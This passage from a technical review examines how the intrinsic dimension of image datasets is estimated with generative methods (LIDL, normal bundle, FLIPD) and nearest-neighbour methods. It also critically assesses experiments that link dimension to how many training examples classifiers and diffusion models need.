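*LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) estimates dimension by adding normally distributed noise to the data and measuring how the density at a data point changes as the noise grows. Suppose the data are points in a plane. If they fill a square, a little noise hardly changes the density at the centre, because about as many points move in as move out. If they lie on a line, noise spreads them into a band, and doubling the noise doubles its width and halves the density on the line. If they are all at one spot, doubling the noise spreads them over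 four times the area and quarters the density.

In D dimensions, noise thins out the data in the D − d directions perpendicular to the manifold. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the density at a point on the manifold is proportional to σ^(d−D). Writing δ for log σ,

log density ≈ (d − D) × δ + constant.

A plot of log density against log δ is therefore roughly a straight line with slope d − D, and adding D to the slope gives d. Tempczyk and colleagues prove that on a smooth manifold the error in this formula stays bounded as the noise shrinks, provided the density around the point isn't close to zero.

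As an example, take data along the horizontal axis of a plane, so that D = 2 and d = 1, with positions drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. After adding noise, the density at distance t from the centre of the line is

1/(2πσ√(1+σ²)) × exp(−t²/(2(1+σ²))).

The density at the centre is 1.584 for σ = 0.1 and 0.780 for σ = 0.2. Its logarithm falls by 0.708 while δ rises by log 2, or 0.693, so the slope is −1.02 and the estimated dimension is 2 − 1.02 = 0.98. The same calculation gives 1.16 at t = 3, where there are few data points. The average estimate over the whole distribution is 0.9995. But if σ rises to 10, the estimate at the centre drops to about 0.01, because the whole line looks like a single point at that scale.

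Nobody knows the density of real data, so Tempczyk and colleagues train a separate normalizing flow to estimate the density at each noise level. They tested this with 10,000 points per dataset and 11 noise levels. For a normal distribution filling all 1,000 dimensions of its space, LIDL's estimate was almost exact, while MLE's was 82% too low and TwoNN's was 86% too low. This case is easy because a flow usually starts from the same kind of noise and has almost nothing to learn. When they stored every coordinate twice, so that d = 1,000 and D = 2,000, LIDL's estimate was 11% too high with one type of flow and 30% too high with another.

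The noise level also sets the scale of the measurement, because LIDL does not count directions in which the data vary by much less than σ. To exclude measurement noise, Tempczyk and colleagues recommend a σ at least ten times as large as that noise. Brightness in MNIST images is rounded to 256 levels, so before training a flow they add a random amount of up to one level to each pixel, which makes the data vary in all D directions. Their rule then requires a σ of at least 0.011, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

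With much smaller noise, the MNIST estimates approached D, and with very large noise they approached 0. On Fashion-MNIST, a group of dark clothes had an estimated dimension of 0 when σ was above 0.1. LIDL users can choose the scale, which is an advantage over nearest-neighbour methods, but the estimate depends on that choice.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Stanczuk and colleagues use the score of a diffusion model. In the example of the line, the score at a point (x, y) has horizontal part −x/(1+σ²) and vertical part −y/σ². If σ = 0.01, a noisy copy of a data point typically lies about 0.01 above or below the line. The vertical part of its score is then around 100 in size, while the horizontal part is rarely more than 3, so the score points almost straight back at the line.

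The same happens near any smooth manifold of limited size, provided the density on it is smooth and nowhere close to zero. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the score at a point close to the manifold points more and more directly towards the nearest point on it as the noise shrinks. Variation in density along the manifold can also pull the score sideways, but this pull is negligible at low noise.

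Their *normal bundle method* makes 4 × D noisy copies of an image (3,136 for an MNIST digit) and computes the score at each. The score vectors point in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, of which there are D − d. To count these directions, the method puts the vectors into a matrix and calculates its singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of D mutually perpendicular directions. It sorts the values from largest to smallest, finds the largest drop and counts the values before it. This count is the approximate rank of the matrix, and subtracting it from D gives d.

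Stanczuk and colleagues tested this on data of known dimension, including synthetic pictures of squares and of blurred spots:

| Data | True d | Normal bundle | MLE (k = 5) | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere in 100 dimensions | 10 | 11 | 9.6 | 11 |
| Sphere in 100 dimensions | 50 | 51 | 35.5 | 51 |
| Winding curve in 100 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Pictures of squares | 20 | 22 | 15.0 | 20 |
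| Pictures of squares | 100 | 100 | 37.7 | 78 |
| Pictures of blurred spots | 20 | 21 | 16.3 | 20 |
| Pictures of blurred spots | 100 | 98 | 39.7 | 18 |

The estimates for the spheres are one too high. A 10-dimensional sphere sits in a flat space of 11 dimensions, and local principal component analysis (PCA) also returned 11 and 51, so the method may have measured the dimension of the flat space instead of that of the curved surface. The curve and the blurred spots are better tests, because they don't fit into a flat space of few dimensions. The method did well on both, though its estimates for the 100-dimensional spots varied more from picture to picture.

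These figures are the highest estimates among the points tested, because Stanczuk and colleagues expect errors mostly to make individual estimates too low. The dimension of real images may differ from one picture to the next, so the highest estimate may not be typical.

### FLIPD

LIDL needs a model for every noise level, and the normal bundle method needs thousands of score vectors per image. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced FLIPD, which obtains LIDL's slope from a single diffusion model. It relies on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes as noise accumulates. When the process only adds noise, this is the same equation that governs how heat spreads. Rewriting it in terms of the score s gives

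d ≈ D + σ² × (divergence of s + |s|²).

The divergence of s is the sum of the rates at which each of its D components changes along its own coordinate. At the centre of the line, s is zero and its divergence is −1/σ² − 1/(1+σ²), so the formula gives 0.99 when σ = 0.1.

Calculating the divergence exactly takes D evaluations, but averaging over a few random directions gives a good approximation. Kamkari and colleagues used 50 random directions for small images and a single one for large photographs. FLIPD took 0.13 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, while the normal bundle method took 10.8 seconds.

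Kamkari and colleagues proved that the formula converges to d, but their proof covers only flat manifolds, which photographs are unlikely to form. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved convergence for curved manifolds and for collections of manifolds of different dimensions with gaps between them.

Their proof also shows that FLIPD's formula equals an average squared distance from x, divided by σ². The average is over all the clean data points that noise could have moved to x, each weighted by how likely that is. At low noise these points scatter around x with standard deviation σ in each of the d directions along the manifold, so the average squared distance is dσ² and the formula gives d.

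An average of squared distances can't be negative, but Kamkari and colleagues got negative estimates from some networks. Leung and colleagues conclude that these networks must have learned the score imperfectly.

The same reasoning leads to a simpler estimator. A denoising network can identify noise that pushes an image off the manifold, but it can't detect noise along the manifold, which only turns one plausible image into another. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* that the denoising loss is at least d, and they use the loss as the estimate. Their estimator needs less memory than the earlier methods, and they ran it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large image generator.

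All these formulas are exact only as the noise goes to zero, where trained networks become unreliable. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) warns that training is stable only down to some minimum noise level, and that stopping there can produce spurious estimates. Kamkari and colleagues instead compute FLIPD at 50 noise levels and look for a *knee*, a bend where the curve levels off. On synthetic data, the estimates at the knees were close to the true dimension.

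### The synthetic benchmark

Kamkari and colleagues compared the methods on points they generated in a few dimensions and placed in a higher-dimensional space. The table gives average estimates. The normal bundle column uses their own rule for locating the drop, because the original rule gave estimates equal to D for every set where D was 800 or 1,000.

| True d | D | FLIPD | Normal bundle | LIDL | ESS | MLE |
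|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 90 | 100 | 89.5 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 135.8 | 162.7 | 112.6 | 99.5 | 27.9 |
| 200 | 800 | 211.5 | 207.2 | 256.0 | 199.3 | 40.7 |
| 400 (curved) | 800 | 454.7 | 410.1 | 607.2 | 385.8 | 57.4 |

The generative methods avoid MLE's severe underestimates, but several of their estimates are at least 25% too high. ESS, which doesn't use a network, gave better averages than FLIPD on the last three sets.

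The comparison is unfair to MLE when D is 800 or more, because Kamkari and colleagues trained the networks on a million points but gave the neighbour methods only 4,096. With k = 1,000, each neighbourhood covered about a quarter of the data. But even at D = 100, where every method had a million points, MLE estimated 50 when the true dimension was 90.

FLIPD's main advantage is on mixtures. On a mixture of parts with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions, its average error per point was 1.3, against 8.5 for LIDL, 21.9 for ESS and 41.1 for MLE. It also put the points of every mixture in the right order of dimension, a result Kamkari and colleagues emphasise. MLE's ranking was also perfect, or within 0.1% of perfect, on all 11 mixtures. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that FLIPD's values for individual points are accurate than that ranking the points requires a generative model.

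The benchmark can't show whether generative models need less data, because it uses a million training points. The tests of LIDL with 10,000 points are better evidence that they do, though the distributions tested were very simple.

### Values for real images

For MNIST, the generative methods give dimensions about ten times as high as those from MLE. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, with the other digits in between. FLIPD gave an average of about 130, whereas the published MLE estimates range from 7 to about 14. Tempczyk and colleagues also report that LIDL's estimates are higher than those of Pope and colleagues.

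Kiani and colleagues repeated the score-based estimate with diffusion models they trained themselves. They again got 66 for the digit 1, but their estimates were lower for the 9 (104 instead of 152) and the 4 (73 instead of 107). For KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, their estimates ranged from 128 to 205.

Their Fashion-MNIST estimates are harder to believe. They are 125 for sneakers, 225 for coats and 596 for pullovers, the last of which is 76% of D. Small grey pictures of pullovers and coats look much alike, so pullovers are unlikely to vary in more than twice as many ways as coats. The average over the ten classes is 299, whereas FLIPD's average for the same dataset is about 170.

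Stanczuk and colleagues support their higher MNIST values with an autoencoder experiment. Reconstruction error fell steeply as the compressed representation grew beyond the dimension estimated by MLE, and levelled off near 150 dimensions. They therefore advise caution about Pope and colleagues' estimates. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) already treats it as established that MLE severely underestimates the dimension of image datasets.

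The autoencoder experiment is only weak evidence, because a network may need more than d numbers to represent d-dimensional data. The same applies to a similar test by Ong and colleagues, which favoured their own nearest-neighbour estimate. MLE's known bias doesn't fully explain the gap. On the two synthetic picture sets with d = 100, MLE gave between 34 and 40. If MNIST digits varied by similar amounts in over 100 independent ways, MLE should have given something in that range, but it gave 13. The two kinds of estimate are more compatible if digits vary a lot in one or two dozen ways, such as slant and stroke width, and very slightly in a hundred more.

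Stanczuk and colleagues' MNIST model uses noise with a standard deviation as low as 0.009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two of the 256 brightness levels, and it moves a 784-pixel image a distance of about 0.25. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1. At this scale the method can count tiny variations in the grey edges of a pen stroke, which hardly change the distances between images that MLE uses.

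For CIFAR-10 and larger photographs, Kamkari and colleagues use FLIPD only to rank images, so they give no dimension estimate to compare with the MLE range of 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10. The largest images they ranked were 1,600 pictures from LAION, a collection of images from the web, each with 786,432 pixel values. They ran FLIPD on the 16,384 numbers into which Stable Diffusion compresses each picture. They argue that this compression preserves the dimension because the encoder and decoder are continuous and nearly undo each other, but they leave testing this to later work.

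### How much depends on the network

Kamkari and colleagues got their values for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST from fully connected networks, in which every unit can receive input from every pixel. These networks can't generate good colour photographs, so for those the researchers used U-Nets, which apply small filters across the picture and are standard in image generation. With U-Nets, the FLIPD curves either had no knee or had one at a negative dimension. This happened even on MNIST, where the U-Nets produced better-looking digits than the fully connected networks, so a model that generates better images can give worse estimates of their dimension.

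They suggest that the filters make a U-Net very good at removing noise from fine detail and less good at removing noise that varies slowly across the picture, but they didn't test this. Stanczuk and colleagues also used a U-Net on MNIST and got plausible numbers. But their method counts directions, so its answer always lies between 0 and D, and an inaccurate score would be harder to notice.

Kamkari and colleagues reply that FLIPD still measures *relative* complexity with either kind of network. Images with high estimates have more detail and texture, and the estimates tend to increase with the image's size after lossless PNG compression. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's estimates and PNG size, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. FLIPD and the normal bundle method used the same U-Nets.

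| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Normal bundle | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| ESS | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Local PCA | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

This shows that FLIPD responds to something systematic in the images, but PNG size is a poor stand-in for dimension. PNG size depends on one image alone, whereas d depends on how that image can vary within the dataset. A photograph of gravel makes a large file, but if the dataset consists only of that photograph turned to different angles, d is 1. Kamkari and colleagues accept that a perfect estimator need not correlate perfectly with PNG size. They also found that U-Nets track PNG size better than fully connected networks do, and suggest that this is because U-Nets and PNG both work on differences between nearby pixels. Part of the correlation may therefore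 come from the network's design.

There is a more basic reason to think that these methods measure the model as well as the data. A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly on a finite set of images would learn the density of those images plus noise. At low noise, each training image would be an isolated point with d = 0. For separate points along a line, Tempczyk and colleagues find that LIDL's slope gives a dimension of zero once the noise is well below the spacing. Any positive estimate at low noise therefore depends on how the network fills the gaps between training images, and different designs may fill them differently.

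The networks filled the gaps well on spheres and simple drawn pictures, where the true dimension was known. A harder test would use realistic pictures whose dimension the experimenter can cap, as Pope and colleagues did for the nearest-neighbour estimators. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) trained diffusion models on such pictures, with dimension capped at 10 and 100, but measured the quality of the generated images, not their dimension.

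## Experiments that change the dimension of the data

To find out whether dimension itself affects learning, an experimenter has to change only the dimension. Pope and colleagues tried to do this in four ways. They varied the number of free inputs to an image generator, resized images, added noise to photographs, and applied geometric transformations to printed letters. Each time, they trained classifiers on increasing numbers of images and compared how many the classifiers needed to reach a given test error on each dataset.

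### Free inputs to an image generator

In the first experiment, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN to make pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free latent entries and the rest set to zero. Every picture had 32 by 32 pixels, so D was always 3,072. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, until it fitted every training image, and tested it on 1,700 others. The network needed more training images to reach the same test error when the pictures were made with more free entries.

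Freeing more entries lengthens the input vector as well as raising the dimension. If the entries follow a standard normal distribution, the vector of 128 inputs has a typical length of 4 when 16 entries are free and 11.3 when all of them are. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, reports that redrawing large latent values until they fall below a threshold gives better individual pictures but less variety. Setting most entries to zero probably has a similar effect, so the 16-entry dogs may be easier partly because they look more typical of their breed. Scaling up the 16 free entries until the input had its usual length would test this, but Pope and colleagues report no such experiment.

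Greater variety can also bring the two classes closer together. If basenjis appear in more poses and against more backgrounds, more of them will resemble some beagle. The estimator gave the same dimension for basenjis with 64 and 128 free entries, so the measured dimension can't explain any difference in learning between those two datasets.

*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) used the same method to generate images of ten dog breeds with 32, 64 and 128 free entries, and trained networks on 8,000 images. The researchers varied a multiplier on the network's output, which controls how much the internal features change during training. A moderate amount of change gave the best test accuracy, and the advantage of the best setting over the others grew with the latent dimension. How much extra dimensions reduce accuracy therefore depends on how one trains the network, and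 a comparison at a single setting may exaggerate the effect. Yeom and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty at higher dimensions to the greater diversity of the images.

*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* applies the method to image generation. It trains diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 BigGAN pictures of basenjis, soap bubbles and goldfish, made from latent vectors with either 10 or 100 free entries. It then compares 256 generated images with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Models trained on the 10-entry pictures had much lower FIDs at every sample size, and the gap widened slightly as the number of training pictures grew.

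This result has two weaknesses. Every model trained for 50 passes through its data, so the number of training steps rose from about 800 at n = 1,000 to about 7,800 at n = 10,000. The improvement with n may come partly from this longer training. An FID calculated from only 256 images is also too high even for a perfect generator, and the excess tends to be larger when the images are more varied. Some of the gap between 10 and 100 entries would therefore remain even if both models had learned their data perfectly.

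### Larger images

Pope and colleagues then kept all 128 latent entries free and varied the ambient dimension D instead. They resized the dog pictures to 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, which takes D from 768 to 196,608. The learning curves hardly differed, and they concluded that D has little or no effect on sample complexity.

The pictures were resized by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies existing pixel values. BigGAN's pictures have 128 pixels a side, so enlarging them to 256 turns each pixel into a block of four identical ones. Every distance between two pictures doubles, and the shape of the dataset stays the same. A classifier that compares distances would therefore give the same answers before and after. ResNet-18 also applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so in its standard form it has the same number of parameters for larger pictures.

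Shrinking the pictures to 16 pixels a side leaves only one pixel in 64. This can lower the intrinsic dimension d as well as D, as Kiani and colleagues found with handwritten characters, but the loss of detail could also make the breeds harder to tell apart.

If D rises and d does not, the new coordinates must be functions of the old ones. The simplest such functions are copies, but others are much more complicated. Kiani and colleagues' curve near the corners of a cube has d = 1 at every D, yet networks failed to learn from it once D was large. The resizing experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that redundant pixels do little harm. It does not cover photographs taken with a better camera, where the extra pixels record new detail.

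### Noise with many dimensions

For the third experiment, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. Noise that varies independently in m directions gives the dataset a dimension of at least m, so this time they knew a lower limit on d. The table gives their estimates, with and without the second bias correction they seem to have applied.

| Noise dimensions | Published, k = 3 | Published, k = 5 | Without the second correction |
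|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 21 | 26 to 28 |
| 256 | 19.7 | 27.6 | 37 to 39 |
| 512 | 30.9 | 42.5 | 57 to 62 |
| 1,024 | 57.1 | 78.3 | 104 to 114 |
| 1,536 | 77.8 | 110.2 | 147 to 156 |
| 2,048 | 110.0 | 153.4 | 205 to 220 |
| 2,560 | 136.1 | 196.6 | 262 to 272 |

The estimates rise steadily but stay far below the dimension of the noise. The number of training images needed mostly followed the same order.

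Pope and colleagues describe the noise in two ways that don't match. In one, they add to the image a random point from an m-dimensional unit cube placed at a random orientation in pixel space. In the other, they replace randomly chosen pixels. An image has only 1,024 pixels, so the count in the second description must refer to the 3,072 separate colour values.

Either procedure damages the picture more as the number of noise dimensions, m, grows. If the noise replaced pixel values, only a sixth of the picture survives at 2,560 dimensions. If the noise was drawn from a unit cube and added to the picture, two noise vectors are typically √(m/6) apart, which is 6.5 for 256 dimensions and 20.7 for 2,560. Two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at the highest setting the noise varies about as much as the pictures do. A network might need more training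 images simply because the objects are harder to see.

The strength of the noise could matter much more than the number of directions. If the noise still varied in 2,560 directions but changed each pixel by at most a millionth of its range, the data would have a mathematical dimension of at least 2,560, but the noise would barely affect a classifier. An experiment could separate the two effects by spreading a fixed total amount of noise over different numbers of directions, but Pope and colleagues did not do this.

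Nakada and Imaizumi had already tried much weaker noise in 2019. Their MNIST experiment included versions with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 in up to 100 directions. The table gives the power of n with which the test error fell.

| Noise dimensions | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of n | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The error fell more slowly when the data had more noise dimensions, as the theory suggests, but the effect was small and not quite steady. Nakada and Imaizumi also ran each setting only ten times and discarded the two runs with the highest errors.

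The change is also much smaller than their formula for the guaranteed error suggests. If clean MNIST has d = 13 and the smoothness s is chosen so that the squared error falls as n^(-0.20), adding 100 dimensions should change the exponent to about −0.03, but the measured exponent was −0.16. The formula covers the hardest target functions of a given smoothness, including ones that depend on the noise. A digit's label doesn't depend on the noise, and the network seems to have learned to ignore most of it.

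In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and the test sets. They compared a two-layer network with kernel methods, which predict a label from the similarity between an image and each training example. On clean images the methods were about equally accurate. As the noise increased, the kernel methods lost accuracy quickly and the network lost it more slowly.

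Ghorbani and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which the label depends on only d₀ of the D directions. The data vary in every direction, but r times as much in each of the d₀ relevant ones as in each of the others. They prove that the number of examples a kernel method needs depends on an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and D/r². With D = 784 and d₀ = 20, the effective dimension is 20 when r = 10 and 196 when r = 2. The intrinsic dimension is nearly 784 in both cases, so it can't explain the change in difficulty. A neural network can do better because it can learn which directions the label depends on.

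A trained network can also remove noise from images it did not see in training. *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* (2025) used MLE with k = 30 to estimate the dimension of images with increasing amounts of noise. The estimated dimension of the pixels rose quickly. The same images were also passed through a pre-trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the estimated dimension of its activations stayed about the same. An estimate based on raw pixels can therefore greatly overstate how much the noise will affect a network.

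### Transformed letters

The fourth experiment used FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J introduced in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). The original version contains 1.12 million pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, made by transforming letters from 1,000 fonts. Pope and colleagues built five versions, using zero to four transformations from among scaling, translation, rotation and shearing (slanting the letter).

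| Transformations | Published, k = 3 | Published, k = 5 | Without the second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 to 4.3 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.6 to 7.9 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 to 10.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.6 to 11.7 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 12.2 to 12.5 |

Without the second correction, the estimates hardly depend on k, which is further evidence that the software applied that correction. The number of training images needed again rose roughly in line with the estimates.

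These estimates are too high. All four transformations are affine maps of the plane, and six numbers specify any affine map, so a finite set of letters transformed this way has a dimension of at most 6. The estimates for four transformations all exceed 6, and they are twice as high without the second correction. The untransformed letters are a finite set of separate pictures, which has dimension 0. With many fonts, neighbouring letters differ mainly in their design, and this variation raises the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates increase with each transformation, but not that the increases match the number of new variables.

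FONTS is still the most natural of the four experiments, because moving or tilting a letter usually leaves its meaning unchanged and the picture clear. But rotation can make some letters harder to tell apart as well as adding a dimension, since an H turned on its side looks like an I with serifs. The version without transformations may also be unusually easy, because a test letter can closely resemble a training letter from a similar font.

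Each transformation also enlarges the set of possible pictures. Rotating letters by up to one degree and rotating them by up to 90 degrees both add one dimension, but the larger rotation traces a much longer path through pixel space. If a network has to see examples all along the path, it needs many more of them for the larger rotation. The experiment varied the number of transformations but not their range, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the larger set of pictures rather than from the added dimensions.

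Experiments on simpler data give clearer evidence about the rate of learning. Koulakis and Seibold fitted a surface to their pictures of drawn shapes, with d from 1 to 4, by fitting a flat patch around each point. The largest distance between the true and the fitted surface fell roughly as n^(-1/d). Doubling the data therefore halves this error at d = 1 but lowers it by only 16% at d = 4. A neural network trained on the four-dimensional pictures improved at that rate or more slowly. The experimenters knew d exactly, but the task was to reconstruct pictures, not to classify them.

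*A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks trained to remove noise from points on known shapes. Different shapes with the same d, such as a sphere and a rolled-up sheet, gave similar exponents. This is good evidence that the shape matters little, but weak evidence about large D, because the ambient dimension was at most 6.

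The number of examples needed need not grow exponentially with dimension. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) describes diffusion models trained on two clusters of points, each on its own flat d-dimensional subspace of a 48-dimensional space. The minimum number of examples a model needed to generate new points, instead of near copies of its training data, grew in proportion to d. Flat clusters are easy to learn because a limited number of directions and spreads describes each one completely.

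### Separating dimension from entanglement

In all these experiments, raising the dimension may also complicate the boundary between classes. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, tried to vary the dimension and the complexity of the boundary separately. They define the *entanglement* of two classes as the number of connected flat pieces that a boundary needs to separate them perfectly. In a plane, the pieces are line segments. Two classes that one straight line can separate have the lowest entanglement, while two spirals wound around each other need many segments.

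The experiments used two kinds of artificial data: two interlocked spirals, which become more entangled as they wind further, and points on either side of a staircase, whose boundary has one, three, five, seven or nine segments. Both datasets start in a plane. Appending coordinates filled with independent random numbers raised both the intrinsic dimension d and the total number of coordinates D, while appending zeros raised only D. A random rotation of the whole dataset then mixed the original two coordinates with the rest.

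Kienitz and colleagues combined five levels of entanglement with 11 values of intrinsic dimension and 11 of ambient dimension, which gave 605 datasets of each kind. For each dataset, they trained a fully connected network and recorded how many training examples it needed to reach a fixed test accuracy. They fitted straight lines to the results, and the table gives the number of extra examples needed for each extra intrinsic dimension.

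| Entanglement level | Spirals | Staircases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 7.0 |
| 5 (highest) | 32.9 | 7.7 |

For the spirals, each extra dimension required almost no additional examples when the classes were easy to separate, and about 33 when they were most entangled. For the staircases, the main difference was between one segment and more than one. Adding zeros made no detectable difference for the spirals but slightly reduced the number of examples needed for the staircases, a reduction that Kienitz and colleagues could not explain.

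They conclude that entanglement is the main cause of sample complexity and dimension a secondary one. Entanglement did have the larger effect over the ranges tested, but it was less than twice as large. For the spirals, the fitted number of examples rose by 168 per unit of winding and by only 10 per unit of d, but the winding ranged over one unit and the dimension over ten. Across those ranges, entanglement therefore added about 168 examples and dimension about 101. For the staircases, the figures are about 109 and 62. A different choice of ranges could reverse the order.

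Their evidence that the two causes interact is stronger, and we would expect an interaction from the simple nearest-neighbour bound. If the labels change at a rate of at most K and the data have volume V, the bound on the error is roughly K × (V/n)^(1/d). Under this bound, reaching a target error ε takes about n = V × (K/ε)^d examples. Each extra dimension therefore multiplies the number of examples by K/ε, so if K/ε is 10, it takes ten times as many. A sharper or more tangled boundary makes this factor larger. We cannot tell from the straight-line fits whether real networks follow this exponential form.

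The experiments support the causal claim in Pope and colleagues' paper only in a limited form. Adding ways for the data to vary generally made learning harder, in their experiments and in later ones. But none of their four manipulations changed d while holding V and K fixed, so we cannot tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from dimension alone. Kienitz and colleagues, who found that dimension matters most when entanglement is high, argue that all the datasets in that paper had high entanglement.

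They repeated their own experiment on photographs, using pairs of similar classes: the digits 8 and 9 from SVHN, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They raised d by adding noise in up to 150 directions. To lower entanglement, they removed up to 90% of the training images, choosing those whose loss had the steepest gradients. They take a steep gradient as a sign that an image is close to the boundary. They replaced the removed images with noisy copies of the remaining ones.

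| | SVHN, 8 and 9 | CIFAR-10, cat and dog |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the removed images | 5.8 points | 8.2 points |
| Adding 150 noise dimensions, all images kept | about 5 points | about 5 points |
| Adding 150 noise dimensions, 90% removed | no detectable change | no detectable change |

The figures are changes in the share of the available training images that the network needed. The second row is approximate because the paper rounds the coefficients to one digit. On these photographs, too, dimension mattered only when the classes were entangled. The two effects were fairly similar in size.

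The photograph experiment has a serious flaw, because removing the images that a network finds hardest makes the task easier by any measure, not just by entanglement. When 90% of the images are noisy copies of the easiest 10%, the dataset also has much less variety and may have a lower dimension. Kienitz and colleagues confirmed that entanglement fell by showing that a linear classifier became more accurate, but that is another measure of how easy the task is. Their results on artificial data are more convincing because they set the boundary themselves.

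### Learning from part of the image

Another way to change the data is to discard part of every image. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images that contained only some of their components. They split the images into components in three ways. Principal component analysis orders directions in pixel space by variance. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, from broad gradients of light to fine detail. Wavelets are similar but describe smaller regions of the image.

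Image data look low-dimensional from this point of view as well. In CIFAR-10, the first five principal components account for 90% of the variance, and the other 3,067 share the remaining 10%. One might expect those 3,067 to contain little of use. But networks learned something about the labels from almost every group of components:

- On ImageNet, a network trained on only the frequencies between 30 and 45 cycles per image reached more than 65% test accuracy, although people can't recognise the objects in these pictures.
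- Every band of frequencies tested on ImageNet gave more than 60%.
- On CIFAR-10, the principal components with the least variance gave 20%, where guessing gives 10%.

Random selections of frequencies also worked, as did single bands for other tasks, such as estimating depth and outlining objects. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the tasks are redundant, meaning that different parts of an image contain much of the same information about the answer.

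Low intrinsic dimension could explain some of this redundancy. Almost every projection of a smooth, bounded d-dimensional manifold onto a flat space of 2d + 1 dimensions keeps distinct points distinct, by a theorem going back to Hassler Whitney. If photographs varied in only 43 ways, 87 generic measurements would be enough to identify each one. The band from 30 to 45 cycles contains roughly 10,600 numbers per colour image. The theorem doesn't cover every choice of band, but it makes it less surprising that many different bands work.

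The redundancy could equally come from the labels. The outline, fur and colour in an image of a dog are all evidence of the dog, and a network may need only one of them. The images could then vary in thousands of independent ways and still be easy to classify, as in Schmidt-Hieber's example of a target function that ignores most of its inputs. The subspace experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure accuracy and not the dimension of the filtered images.

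They also show that a network can fail to use information that is present in the images. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on complete ImageNet pictures and then removed all frequencies below 30 from the test images, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Other networks could learn from the fine detail that remained, but this one had relied on the coarse structure. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which makes the fastest progress in the directions where the data vary most. A network can therefore learn two datasets with the same d at different speeds if the information about the labels lies in directions with different amounts of variance.

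## Comparisons between datasets and between classes

Instead of changing the data, researchers can compare existing datasets, or classes within one dataset, and check whether those with a higher estimated dimension are harder to classify. This uses real images, but the datasets differ in much more than intrinsic dimension.

### Record accuracies

Pope and colleagues compared their estimates of d with the best test accuracy published for each dataset at the time, and found that accuracy tended to be lower on datasets with higher d.

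| Dataset | Classes | d (k = 20) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN | 10 | 19 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 43 | 88.55% |

Error does not always rise with d. CIFAR-100 and SVHN both have a lower d than CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100's error is ten times as high (6.49% against 0.63%) and SVHN's is more than one and a half times as high. The rank correlation between d and error is 0.7, and a random ordering of five datasets would give a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time.

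The number of classes matches the errors in the table better. The error is below 1% on the three datasets with ten classes, 6% on the one with 100 classes, and 11% on the one with 1,000. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so neither n nor D can explain the gap between their errors. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and some of its classes, such as maples and oaks, look much alike.

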